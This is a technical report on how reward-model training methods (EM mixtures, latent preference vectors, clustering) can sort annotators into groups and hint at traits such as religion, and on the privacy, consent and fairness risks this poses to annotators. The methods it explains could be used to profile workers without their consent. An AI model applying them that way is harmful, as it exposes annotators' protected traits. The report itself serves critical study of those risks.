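# Ethical and Safety Risks of Inferring Annotator Groups from Preference Data

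## What preference data records about the people who produce it

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called annotators, to compare answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better one, often repeating this several hundred times. The records of these picks are preference data, which developers use to train chatbots to give answers more like the ones people prefer. Annotators are asked only about the answers, but several hundred picks by one person form a pattern that depends on that person's values and habits as well as on the quality of the answers. A model in training, or an analyst who studies the records later, can use such patterns to sort annotators into groups of like-minded people without asking them which group they belong to.

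*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply offers the support of the user's faith, and the other offers a secular reminder that healing takes time. An annotator who picks the religious reply once may just find it better written. If the same annotator picks the religious reply in forty of fifty such pairs, anyone who reads the record will start to suspect something about the annotator's religion.

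### From comparisons to a trained model

A chatbot begins as a language model trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. Developers then train it to imitate good answers written by people. But these answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

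The usual next step is to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Developers often build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which produces words, with one that produces a number. They adjust it until the answers annotators picked score higher than the ones they rejected. Then the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the chatbot's behaviour from changing too much. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

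What connects the scores to the picks is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer a has the score s(a) and answer b has the score s(b), the probability that an annotator prefers a is the logistic function of the difference:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b))))

When two responses have equal scores, the probability that an annotator picks either one is one half. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. Adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible.

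Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs no separate reward model. To score an answer, developers divide the probability that the chatbot in training gives it by the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives it, then multiply the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. Training uses these scores in the Bradley-Terry formula and directly raises the probability of the answers people preferred relative to those they rejected.

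Both methods use a score for each answer and have no term for the annotator. Liu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism, so any disagreement between two annotators counts as chance. If 60 of 100 annotators firmly want the religious reply to the grieving user and 40 firmly want the secular one, the formula fits a lead of about 0.4 points for the religious reply. It would fit the same lead if all 100 were close to indifferent and leaned slightly towards the religious reply. A common repair gives each annotator a reliability number that multiplies the difference in scores, so that a careful annotator follows the scores more closely than a careless one. But all annotators still share one set of scores, so in this example the repair can only count the 40 as unreliable.

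Disagreement between annotators often seems to reflect differing views more than carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples and error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. To tell whether annotators have different preferences or are indifferent, however, an analyst needs several choices known to come from the same person.

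The analyst also needs pairs of answers that differ in a way related to the trait being inferred. If both replies to the grieving user are secular, the annotator's pick carries no information about religion. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four replies to everyday prompts from 21 language models, and on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values. When the researchers instead asked for four replies that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. They then built a dataset, Community Alignment, on this principle so that models could learn from people whose values ordinary datasets miss. The same design presumably makes each pick reveal more about the annotator.

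### What a dataset holds besides the choice

The most important extra field is the annotator ID, a code that links all the labels one person gave without naming that person. Many datasets hold a good deal more. PRISM, a public dataset that researchers at Oxford and elsewhere collected in late 2023, is a well-documented case. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Of these, 1,396 went on to hold conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own opening prompts, received up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. Ratings of this kind convert easily into comparisons. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers, and for each participant the public files include:

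- an annotator ID, which the researchers derived from the participant's worker ID on the recruitment platform Prolific and which joins the survey to every conversation;
- the date and time, to the second, at which the participant finished the survey and each conversation, and how long each took;
- every prompt in the participant's own words, with written feedback on each conversation that averages 29 words;
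- ratings of the reasons for a choice, among them how far the answer "reflected my values or cultural perspective";
- two short texts, one about how an AI should behave and one about the participant's own values and beliefs;
- survey answers on age, gender, marital status, employment, education, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence, and, in the participant's own words, ethnicity and religion.

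Participants could answer "Prefer not to say" to the demographic questions, but they still had to write prompts, which can reveal something about the person who wrote them. People wrote about abortion, religion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships. Kirk and colleagues found that women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and that older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones. These were only tendencies, and each topic drew a mixed set of people. Even participants who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, rated the answers differently.

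Datasets for other labelling tasks can include even more sensitive fields. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators differ, lists political ideology, race, LGBTQ status and trans status among the characteristics its datasets record.

At the other end are datasets with no annotator IDs at all. The best known is the one Anthropic released in 2022 to train a helpful and harmless assistant, usually called HH. Zhang and colleagues compare it with PRISM and with Community Alignment:

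| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Choices linked to individual annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Written feedback | None | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

The HH annotators made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average, many times the median in either of the other datasets. With annotator IDs, the data would be a detailed record of 115 people, but without them an outsider cannot tell which comparisons came from the same person. Some datasets fall in between. HelpSteer2 first gave only the mean of five annotators' scores, and its makers later added the individual scores, a practice that Xu and colleagues want others to adopt. Individual scores show that people disagreed about one answer, but IDs are needed to show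 that the same person dissented again on the next.

Even when picks are linked to an annotator ID, a few of them are poor evidence about that person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which one annotator rated answers to two similar prompts. The median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, in more than half of these cases. Some of this inconsistency may come from working conditions. Most research treats differences between annotators as stable traits, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that judgments also vary with the annotator's state while working. A pattern in the picks can therefore reflect a temporary state as well as a lasting view.

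### Who the annotators are and who sees their data

Many annotators are gig workers. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes two kinds of marketplace: general platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone can post small paid tasks, and companies that deal only in data labelling, such as Scale AI and Surge AI. OpenAI contracts with Scale AI, and Microsoft with Surge AI. Much of the work goes to countries such as Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela, where some annotators earn as little as two dollars an hour. A smaller number of annotators are specialists, such as doctors who label medical answers. Annotators for the research datasets earn more. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour, and Community Alignment's annotators, whom Meta hired through a labelling platform, earned between $28 and $90.

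Annotators can be ordinary users as well as workers. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces one of these screens and presumes that the user's choice will help train a future reward model.

Several companies can handle an annotator's choice in commercial data work. The platform holds the worker's account and can track the work closely; workers in Venezuela and Colombia described strict timers on their tasks. A vendor such as Scale AI, which may own the platform, sells the labels to an AI company, which trains the model. The public sees only what these companies choose to release, and workers often see even less. Privacy International cites a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that Kenyan annotators on the platform Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it, and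 that some did not know what their labels were for. Outsiders also learn little about the workers. According to an analysis cited by Xu and colleagues, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

A dataset published without annotator IDs may well have had them earlier. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the designer of a training pipeline has to decide whether to remove an annotator who gives too many unexpected responses. Applying such a rule requires a record of each annotator's choices. The firms that run these quality checks are therefore best placed to infer annotator groups, whatever data they later publish.

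PRISM's data also passed through several organisations, which its creators documented. Prolific recruited the participants, one company's software hosted the survey, and a separate research platform hosted the conversations. Twelve of the 21 models ran on commercial providers' servers, so those firms received participants' prompts too. The researchers then published the files on two public websites. The records could still be linked to participants after the study ended. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 of the same people and, with their consent, joined their new answers to the old. By then the researchers had trained a model with a latent vector for each annotator ID, a list of numbers summarising that person's preferences. The returning participants tried the model that had learned from their ratings.

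### Groups, traits and identities

People may have quite different worries about records of annotators' preferences. An annotator might appear in the files only as number 212 and nearly always prefer religious replies.

An analyst may find that annotator 212 makes choices similar to those of 300 other annotators, and group them all together. This is an inferred group, which is a set of annotators whom a model or an analyst has grouped based only on their choices. The group needs no name, and the analyst may not know what its members have in common outside the task. They may share a religion, or only a preference for warm, wordy answers.

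A trait is a fact about a person, such as being Catholic, being 60 years old or having a disability. Trait inference is estimating a trait that the person has not disclosed, and an analyst can attempt it without knowing who annotator 212 is. Some traits are protected, meaning that the law prohibits discrimination based on them or restricts the processing of data about them. Protected traits vary by law, but they typically include religion, ethnicity and disability.

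The identity of annotator 212 is the specific person behind that number. Re-identification means linking the record back to that person. It can succeed without any information about the person's groups or traits, for example if 212 mentioned an employer and a home town in a prompt.

Sorting annotators into groups, inferring their traits and identifying them can happen separately. A model can sort annotators without anyone estimating a trait, and an analyst can guess a trait correctly without ever learning a name. Rules do not always cover all three. PRISM's terms of use forbid attempts to re-identify participants or to infer "personal identities or sensitive information" about them. The terms plainly cover identities and probably cover most protected traits, but it is much less clear whether they cover sorting participants into unlabeled groups.

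Researchers disagree about what developers should do with inferred groups. One proposal is to use them so a model can serve people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Another is to audit the groups and disclose the results so outsiders can see whose preferences a model has learned. A third is to collect, train on or release the data in ways that keep anyone from recovering the groups.

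## How a model sorts annotators into groups

Suppose that annotators fall into two equally large groups, and that a developer already knows how each group behaves. Members of group A pick a blunt answer over a gentle one 80 per cent of the time, and members of group B do so 30 per cent of the time. Annotator 212 compares ten such pairs and picks the blunt answer eight times.

A member of A is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely as a member of B to make a blunt pick, and 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, times as likely to make a gentle one. If the picks are independent, the developer can multiply these factors:

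(0.8/0.3)^8 × (0.2/0.7)^2 ≈ 209

The odds are about 209 to 1 that annotator 212 belongs to A, a probability of 99.5 per cent. Even if only one annotator in ten belonged to A, the same picks would give odds of 23 to 1, or about 96 per cent.

How confidently a model can assign an annotator to a group depends heavily on how much the groups' choices differ. If members of A pick the blunt answer 60 per cent of the time and members of B 50 per cent, an annotator who picks it six times in ten has only about a 55 per cent probability of belonging to A. At that rate, the annotator would have to judge about 230 pairs before the probability reached 99 per cent. The typical annotator in PRISM or Community Alignment made far fewer comparisons, and few of those would have set a blunt answer against a gentle one. The annotators behind Anthropic's HH dataset made many more comparisons.

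The calculation also treats every pick as independent evidence. If an annotator's judgments shift with tiredness or mood, ten picks from one sitting provide less evidence than ten picks from ten different days, so the calculated odds are too high.

In practice developers know neither the groups nor their rates, and have to estimate both from the picks.

### A separate reward model for each group

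One way to do this is to fit a mixture. The developer chooses a number of groups, K, gives each group its own reward model, and looks for the K sets of scores that best explain everybody's picks. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, developed a version for language models. The quantity to maximise is the likelihood, meaning the probability of all the picks in the dataset:

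L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ ηₖ ∏ⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here ηₖ is the share of annotators in group k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the Bradley-Terry probability of annotator i's j-th pick, computed with group k's scores. The inner product runs over all of one annotator's picks because an annotator stays in the same group throughout. The developer needs annotator IDs to compute it. The sum runs over the groups because each annotator's group is unknown, and the outer product runs over all annotators.

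Maximising this directly is hard. To fit a group's scores, the developer has to know who is in the group, and to work out who is in the group, the developer has to know its scores. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, gets around the problem by starting from a guess and alternating between two steps. The expectation step holds the scores fixed and gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each group:

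γᵢₖ = ηₖ ∏ⱼ Pₖ(i, j) / Σₗ ηₗ ∏ⱼ Pₗ(i, j)

This is the same calculation as for annotator 212, but with current guesses instead of known rates. The maximisation step then holds these probabilities fixed, sets each group's share ηₖ to the average of γᵢₖ over all annotators, and refits each group's reward model to everyone's picks, weighting annotator i's picks by γᵢₖ. If an annotator has a 99.5 per cent probability of belonging to group A, their picks count almost fully towards A's scores and hardly at all towards B's.

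One round can be done by hand. For example, three annotators might each judge ten blunt-or-gentle pairs, with a starting guess that the groups are equally large and have rates of 80 and 30 per cent.

| Annotator | Blunt picks in ten | Probability of group A |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | 8 | 99.5% |
| 213 | 5 | 20% |
| 214 | 3 | 0.3% |

Averaging the last column lowers group A's estimated share from 50 to 40 per cent. Refitting the rates with these weights moves group A's rate from 80 to 75 per cent and group B's from 30 to 39 per cent. The process then repeats from the new figures until they settle.

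The final groups can depend on the starting guess. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge this, and they start from a simpler clustering of the annotators. They suggest that annotators' demographics could supply the starting guess instead. A developer who did this would no longer be grouping people by their choices alone, even though every later step used only those choices.

Their own method uses direct preference optimisation, so it trains a copy of the chatbot for each group instead of a reward model. It produces K chatbots and a table of each annotator's probability of belonging to each group. The developer can offer each group its own chatbot or merge them, for instance to protect the group that the merged chatbot serves worst.

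The researchers tested the method on 1,500 simulated annotators, who each answered 32 questions in line with opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. For each country, they picked the resulting model that suited it best. These models predicted the held-out preferences with 71 to 77 per cent accuracy, against 68 to 75 per cent for a single model trained on everyone. The single model was slightly more accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, although the separate models gave preferred answers a larger lead. The test measures how well the best-suited model predicts each country's preferences, but not how many of the simulated annotators ended up in the right group.

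EM can also sort people who never signed up to annotate. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, apply it to chatbot users who now and then see two answers and click on the better one. They want to separate "attentive" users from "casual" ones who click at random. Their idea is to take one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If μ is the rate at which people in general prefer the stronger model's answer, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

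1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

EM then estimates η for every user, and the developer trains only on labels from users with high scores. The basic version uses only the record of which model won, not what the user asked or what the answers contained. It therefore takes little compute, but a user who has good reasons to like the weaker model's style gets the same low score as one who clicks without reading.

### A vector for each annotator

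A mixture forces everyone into one of K types, while real preferences probably vary by degrees. Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, gives each annotator a latent vector instead. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents the text.
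2. An encoder, which is a second network, takes several pairs that one annotator has judged, with the picks marked. It outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of that person's latent vector, in effect a best guess and a margin of error.
3. The training program draws a vector z from this distribution and attaches it to the representation of a new answer. The reward model turns the two together into a score.

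The same answer can therefore score high for one annotator and low for another. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

E[log P(pick | z)] − β · KL(q(z | picks) ‖ p(z))

The first term is larger when the vector helps predict the annotator's picks. The second is a penalty, scaled by the constant β, for how far the encoder's distribution for this person, q, lies from p, a standard bell curve shared by all annotators. The penalty keeps the encoder from overfitting to a few picks.

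The model gives similar vectors to annotators with similar preferences, so nobody has to choose a number of groups. When Poddar and colleagues plotted the vectors from a test with two types of simulated user, each type formed a separate cluster.

The method needs very little data about people. Beyond what ordinary preference training uses, it requires only several labelled pairs known to come from the same annotator. It uses no names or demographic fields, and in the language tests the encoder worked from two to eight answers. Once trained, the encoder can also turn a new person's choices into a vector without further training. The researchers also let the system choose which comparisons to show, favouring those whose answers would narrow down the vector most. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions. Whoever decides which pairs an annotator sees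 can presumably reduce the number of answers needed in the same way.

The accuracy figures come from simulated users. In one test, half of the users always preferred the more helpful of two answers and the other half always preferred the more honest one, according to scores already in the dataset. The method predicted 75 per cent of their choices correctly, while a single reward model predicted 50 per cent, no better than chance. With four types of user, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, which makes the gap larger than it would be among real annotators, who often agree.

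Kim and Kim (2026) later found the method less dependable. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they trained it on newer language models and found that it often suffers posterior collapse, a known failure of this family of methods. The encoder produces the same output for everyone, and the reward model ignores the vector. They blame noisy feedback and the reward model's access to the full text of the answers, which lets it predict many picks without any information about the person. With four types of simulated user, collapse occurred at every setting of β they tried.

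Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning, invents an opposite for each annotator. This "swap annotator" judges the same pairs and always makes the opposite pick. Kim and Kim had noticed that when the original method works, the two annotators' mean vectors are mirror images, with every sign reversed, while their variances are the same. When it collapses, the means are identical too. Their method therefore adds a penalty that shrinks as the means approach mirror images and the variances approach equality, a condition that an encoder cannot meet if it ignores the picks. The method also allows distributions other than a bell curve, and it gives the vector more weight in the score when a person's preference signal is strong.

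This raised accuracy on the four-type test to 62.2 per cent with the larger of two language models, compared with 57.1 per cent for the original method and 57.4 per cent for a single reward model. With two types, the gain was about one point. In that test the original method had not collapsed and its vectors differed between users, but it was no more accurate than the single reward model. A developer can evidently have vectors that differ between users but are of little use.

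Collapse is also more likely when each person supplies few labels. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* when they adapted the method to federated learning, in which people's data stays on their own devices. As part of their solution, each device sends the mean of its user's latent vector to a central server. The server clusters these means and sends each device its group assignment, and training then pulls the user's vector towards a reference point for that group. The server therefore has each user's group assignment, even though the raw choices never leave the device.

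### Clustering a finished dataset

Anyone with a finished dataset that includes annotator IDs can cluster the annotators with standard tools, without using mixtures or latent vectors. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) clustered annotators who had labelled short texts for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. The only information the datasets gave about each annotator was an anonymous number.

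One method first measures how well each pair of annotators agrees on the items they both labelled. For tasks with one label per item, it uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people agree on 80 per cent of items and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Where an item can have several labels, the method uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels two people share divided by the number that either of them used. The distance between two annotators is one minus their agreement. The k-means algorithm then places a chosen number of centres, assigns each annotator to the nearest, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats the last two steps.

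In a dataset of posts in Nigerian Pidgin, k-means sorted eleven annotators into clusters of three, three and five. Belay and colleagues set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one item, and they prefer an odd number to prevent ties when the clusters later vote on a label. k-means would therefore have returned three clusters even if the annotators had differed only by chance, so the clusters do not show that the annotators held three distinct outlooks.

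An analyst can measure agreement only between people who labelled the same items. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts and so almost never judged the same answers. An analyst can instead compare labelling habits, such as how often each person picks the longer, blunter or more religious answer. Chidambaram and colleagues used a clustering of this sort as a baseline for their mixture. They ran k-means on numerical representations of the answers and trained one model per cluster. On the simulated opinion polls, the baseline's accuracy was within one percentage point of the mixture's for all four countries. If that holds for real annotators, an outsider with a published dataset and an ordinary laptop could find much the same groups as the developer who trained the model.

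### What the choices cannot settle

Chidambaram and colleagues also proved a limit on what comparisons can reveal. Suppose each annotator's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and the weights differ from person to person. If each annotator makes only one choice between two answers, even data from infinitely many annotators is not enough to work out how the weights are distributed in the population.

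One counterexample is enough for the proof. Suppose half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have the exact opposite. If the first half pick the blunt answer 80 per cent of the time, the second half pick it 20 per cent of the time, and overall it wins 50 per cent of comparisons. The two halves cancel out in the same way for every other pair. This divided population therefore produces the same data as one in which nobody has a preference.

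The result holds only when each annotator makes a single choice. With two choices from each person, the divided population can be distinguished, because its members make the same kind of pick both times in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for indifferent people. The paper's abstract extends the limit to finite data from each user, but the proof covers only the single choice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), drops the condition altogether. It states that pairwise preferences from differing annotators cannot identify the distribution from finite data, and it credits the result to different authors. The proven result does not apply to a dataset that links dozens of picks to each ID, although the survey's wording, read literally, would reassure annotators.

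One of two ways past the limit is to offer three answers and ask for the best. In a population split between people who strongly prefer a gentle answer and people who strongly prefer a blunt one, hardly anyone picks a neutral answer, whereas indifferent people would pick it a third of the time. Using a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one such choice per person is enough in principle. The answers must vary sufficiently in their features, what an annotator sees must not depend on that annotator's preferences, and the distribution of weights must not have extremely long tails.

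In practice the gain was modest. The researchers simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and had each annotator make one choice. When annotators chose between two options, the best models reached 52 and 55 per cent accuracy for the opposite types. With three options, they reached 58 per cent for both. Models trained with the true type labels reached 76 and 77 per cent.

The other way is to collect many varied comparisons from each person. Recovering one person's weights takes at least as many comparisons as there are features, and realistic reward models have thousands of features. Sorting people into a few groups takes far fewer comparisons per person, because the members' combined picks determine the group's scores. Each member needs to make only enough picks to show which group they belong to, as in the example of annotator 212.

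Some ambiguities remain no matter how much data one person supplies. Cai and Li consider a user who picks the stronger model's answer 60 per cent of the time. The user may be fully attentive, if people in general prefer that answer 60 per cent of the time, or may have an attentiveness of only 0.2, if everyone who pays attention prefers it. Both explanations fit the user's clicks equally well. To choose between them, the developer needs outside information, such as a few dozen comparisons labelled by experts. The same person can therefore be labelled diligent or careless depending on an assumption that has nothing to do with them.

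### How many groups to look for

A mixture model needs a value for K, the number of groups, and the data may not support a large one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, tested this with 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They drew 4,000 simulated users from these personas and gave each user five comparisons. They ran a version of EM that puts each user in the most likely group instead of assigning a probability to every group.

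Performance was better with two groups than with one, but got worse with three and with five. The researchers suggest that smaller groups leave too little data for each reward model, or that EM converged to a poor solution. Five comparisons per user are also very few for telling groups apart.

The experiment measured how closely the groups' combined scores matched the average preference of the whole population, not whether users were in sensible groups. K = 2 was the most useful of the values tried for that purpose and with that amount of data. Its success cannot mean that there were two kinds of people, because the simulated population contained 200 different sets of preferences. An analyst with more picks per person might well find that five groups work better, and the same annotators would then belong to different groups.

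A developer who only wants to learn the average preference may not need groups. The sign estimator ignores annotator IDs and trains the reward model to predict which answer most people prefer, without trying to match the size of the majority. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the direction of the average preference if individual preferences are spread symmetrically around it. In their experiment, the estimator beat EM at every number of groups they tried. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* reports that it also outperformed several other approaches that model groups explicitly.

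### What a reward model learns without annotator IDs

Without annotator IDs, an ordinary reward model can learn only how often people prefer one answer to another. If two populations prefer an answer equally often, the model fits the same scores to both, even if one is split between strong opposing preferences and everyone in the other has the same weak preference.

The groups still affect the scores. Aouad and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the data, the standard method produces a weighted average of the annotators' preferences that gives less weight to people with firm views than to people who waver. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators lean towards an answer by one point, and so pick it 73 per cent of the time, while the other 30 per cent detest it and never pick it. The answer still wins 51 per cent of comparisons, so the model scores it as the better one. The strength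 of the minority's dislike has no effect on the result, and nobody could tell from the scores that the minority exists.

Even without IDs, more elaborate reward models can do slightly better. Some learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range is a sign that people may disagree about the answer. But as Poddar and colleagues point out, such a model cannot predict what a particular person would prefer.

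Even without annotator IDs, a reward model can learn something about a group from the prompts its members write. If religious annotators tend to write prompts about faith, the model can learn to score religious replies higher after such prompts, though it would do the same for anyone who wrote a similar prompt. Chidambaram and colleagues rule this out by assuming that prompts are assigned at random, which is reasonable for hired annotators who work through a queue but wrong for people who write their own prompts.

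How much a developer gains from knowing more about annotators depends on what the developer wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) examines an ideal dataset in which every pair has a label from each type of user. With such data, training can find the single chatbot that is best for the average of all types, but the method that guarantees this uses only the pairs on which every type agreed. To use the other pairs, a developer has to go back to training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores.

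Annotators can't tell that a model is sorting them into groups. The comparison screen looks the same whether or not the developer later fits a mixture to their picks, and no one asks them about religion, age or politics. The developer may not know much more, since EM's table of probabilities and the latent vectors can both go straight into training without anyone examining them. Still, the inference doesn't happen by accident, because someone has to keep the annotator IDs and write training code that uses them. For a mixture, someone also has to decide how many groups to use.

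## The case for keeping the groups and using them

Developers have a reason to do the extra work of keeping annotator IDs and fitting group models. Anyone who trains one chatbot on many people's choices has to combine them somehow, and every way of combining them favours some people over others. A developer who ignores the groups still favours some people, usually the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about training methods in general, stating that each one "implicitly defines a collective decision rule".

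People who favour keeping and using annotator groups treat disagreement as information. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and concluded that developers routinely discard real differences of outlook as noise. In one study they describe, students and community members labelled tweets from vulnerable populations in Chicago. The students consistently underestimated the aggression, flagging fewer posts as aggressive than the community members did. If most of the annotators had been students, a majority vote would have counted the labels from the people who knew the community best as errors.

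Munir and colleagues also found that working conditions produce some of the agreement in these datasets. Annotators report that platforms reject their work and withhold payment when they don't give the expected answer, so they learn to give the label the client seems to want. Recorded disagreement may therefore understate how much annotators differ.

### How a single score combines many people

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which side an ordinary reward model takes. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences a pick but never reaches the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They proved that when hidden context is present, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average rate of winning against the available answers:

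BC(a) = (1/m) Σ_b P(a beats b)

Here m is the number of answers, and P(a beats b) is the share of all annotators' picks between a and b that go to a. The reward model's scores differ from the Borda counts but give the same ranking. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear.

With only two answers, this amounts to a majority vote. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators benefit slightly from answer A, and 40 per cent benefit greatly from answer B:

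| | Share of annotators | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Minority | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 4.0 |

If all annotators pick the answer that benefits them more, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. This gives A a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, the same as the religious reply to the grieving user. Training therefore pushes the chatbot towards A, even though B does far more good on average.

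Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little convenience, while poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

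The 60/40 result depends on people always picking the answer that benefits them more. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose less consistently when they have little at stake. If the benefits in the table are scores in that formula, the majority picks A only 73 per cent of the time and the minority picks B almost always. B then wins 56 per cent of comparisons. The reward model ranks the answers correctly, but it scores B only about 0.25 points higher, far less than the 3.4-point difference in average benefit.

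With three or more answers, the winner may be one that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average benefit of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda count.

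The outcome also depends on which replies the developer shows. The same paper analysed a Pew survey of 5,101 people on how likely they were to consider an electric car. A modest change in how often each reply appeared in the comparisons changed which reply had the highest Borda count. The average benefit of each reply, which the researchers estimated from the survey, doesn't depend on how often the reply appears.

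### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed a different rule, which they took from egalitarian theories of justice. The developer trains one chatbot to make the worst-off group as well off as possible:

maximise over π: min_u F_u(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the chatbot, F_u(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives the chatbot's answers, and the last term is the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting chatbot. The developer first uses expectation-maximisation to fit a reward model to each group. Then, in every round of training, the program finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. As it improves, another group's score may become the lowest.

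The researchers first tested how a single reward model affects a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two opposing sets of preferences and varied how many annotators of each kind the data contained.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

At ten to one, the reward model predicts the minority's picks less accurately than a coin toss would. The researchers then trained chatbots for three such pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original chatbot. The max-min chatbots won between 54.5 and 60 per cent of comparisons for each of the six groups. Chatbots trained with a single reward model on ten-to-one data won 45 or 46 per cent for the minorities.

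That comparison overstates the benefit of the max-min method, because the method's own training data seems to have been evenly split between the groups. Single-reward chatbots trained on evenly split data had win rates of 52 to 56 per cent. The max-min chatbots' win rates were 0.8 to 8 percentage points higher, on a test of only 50 prompts.

Uneven data is a serious problem for the method. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reran one of the method's experiments with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority had to make up about 20 per cent of the data before the method served it nearly as well as the majority. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so a group with 100 comparisons has about ten times the error of a group with 10,000. Training then optimises the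 chatbot against a reward model that describes the minority's preferences badly.

Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that the groups have some tastes in common. It writes each group's preferences as

θ_u = B · w_u

The matrix B describes a few shared traits, such as a preference for correct or concise answers, and the developer estimates it from all annotators' choices. The weights w_u measure how much each trait matters to group u. The developer therefore only has to estimate a few weights from a small group's data, instead of a whole reward model.

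In a test with film reviews and a minority of 1 per cent, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 when training on the minority's true preferences. With maths problems and a minority of 5 per cent, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.29. But at 15 and 20 per cent, the original max-min method did better on the maths problems, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared traits only made the results worse.

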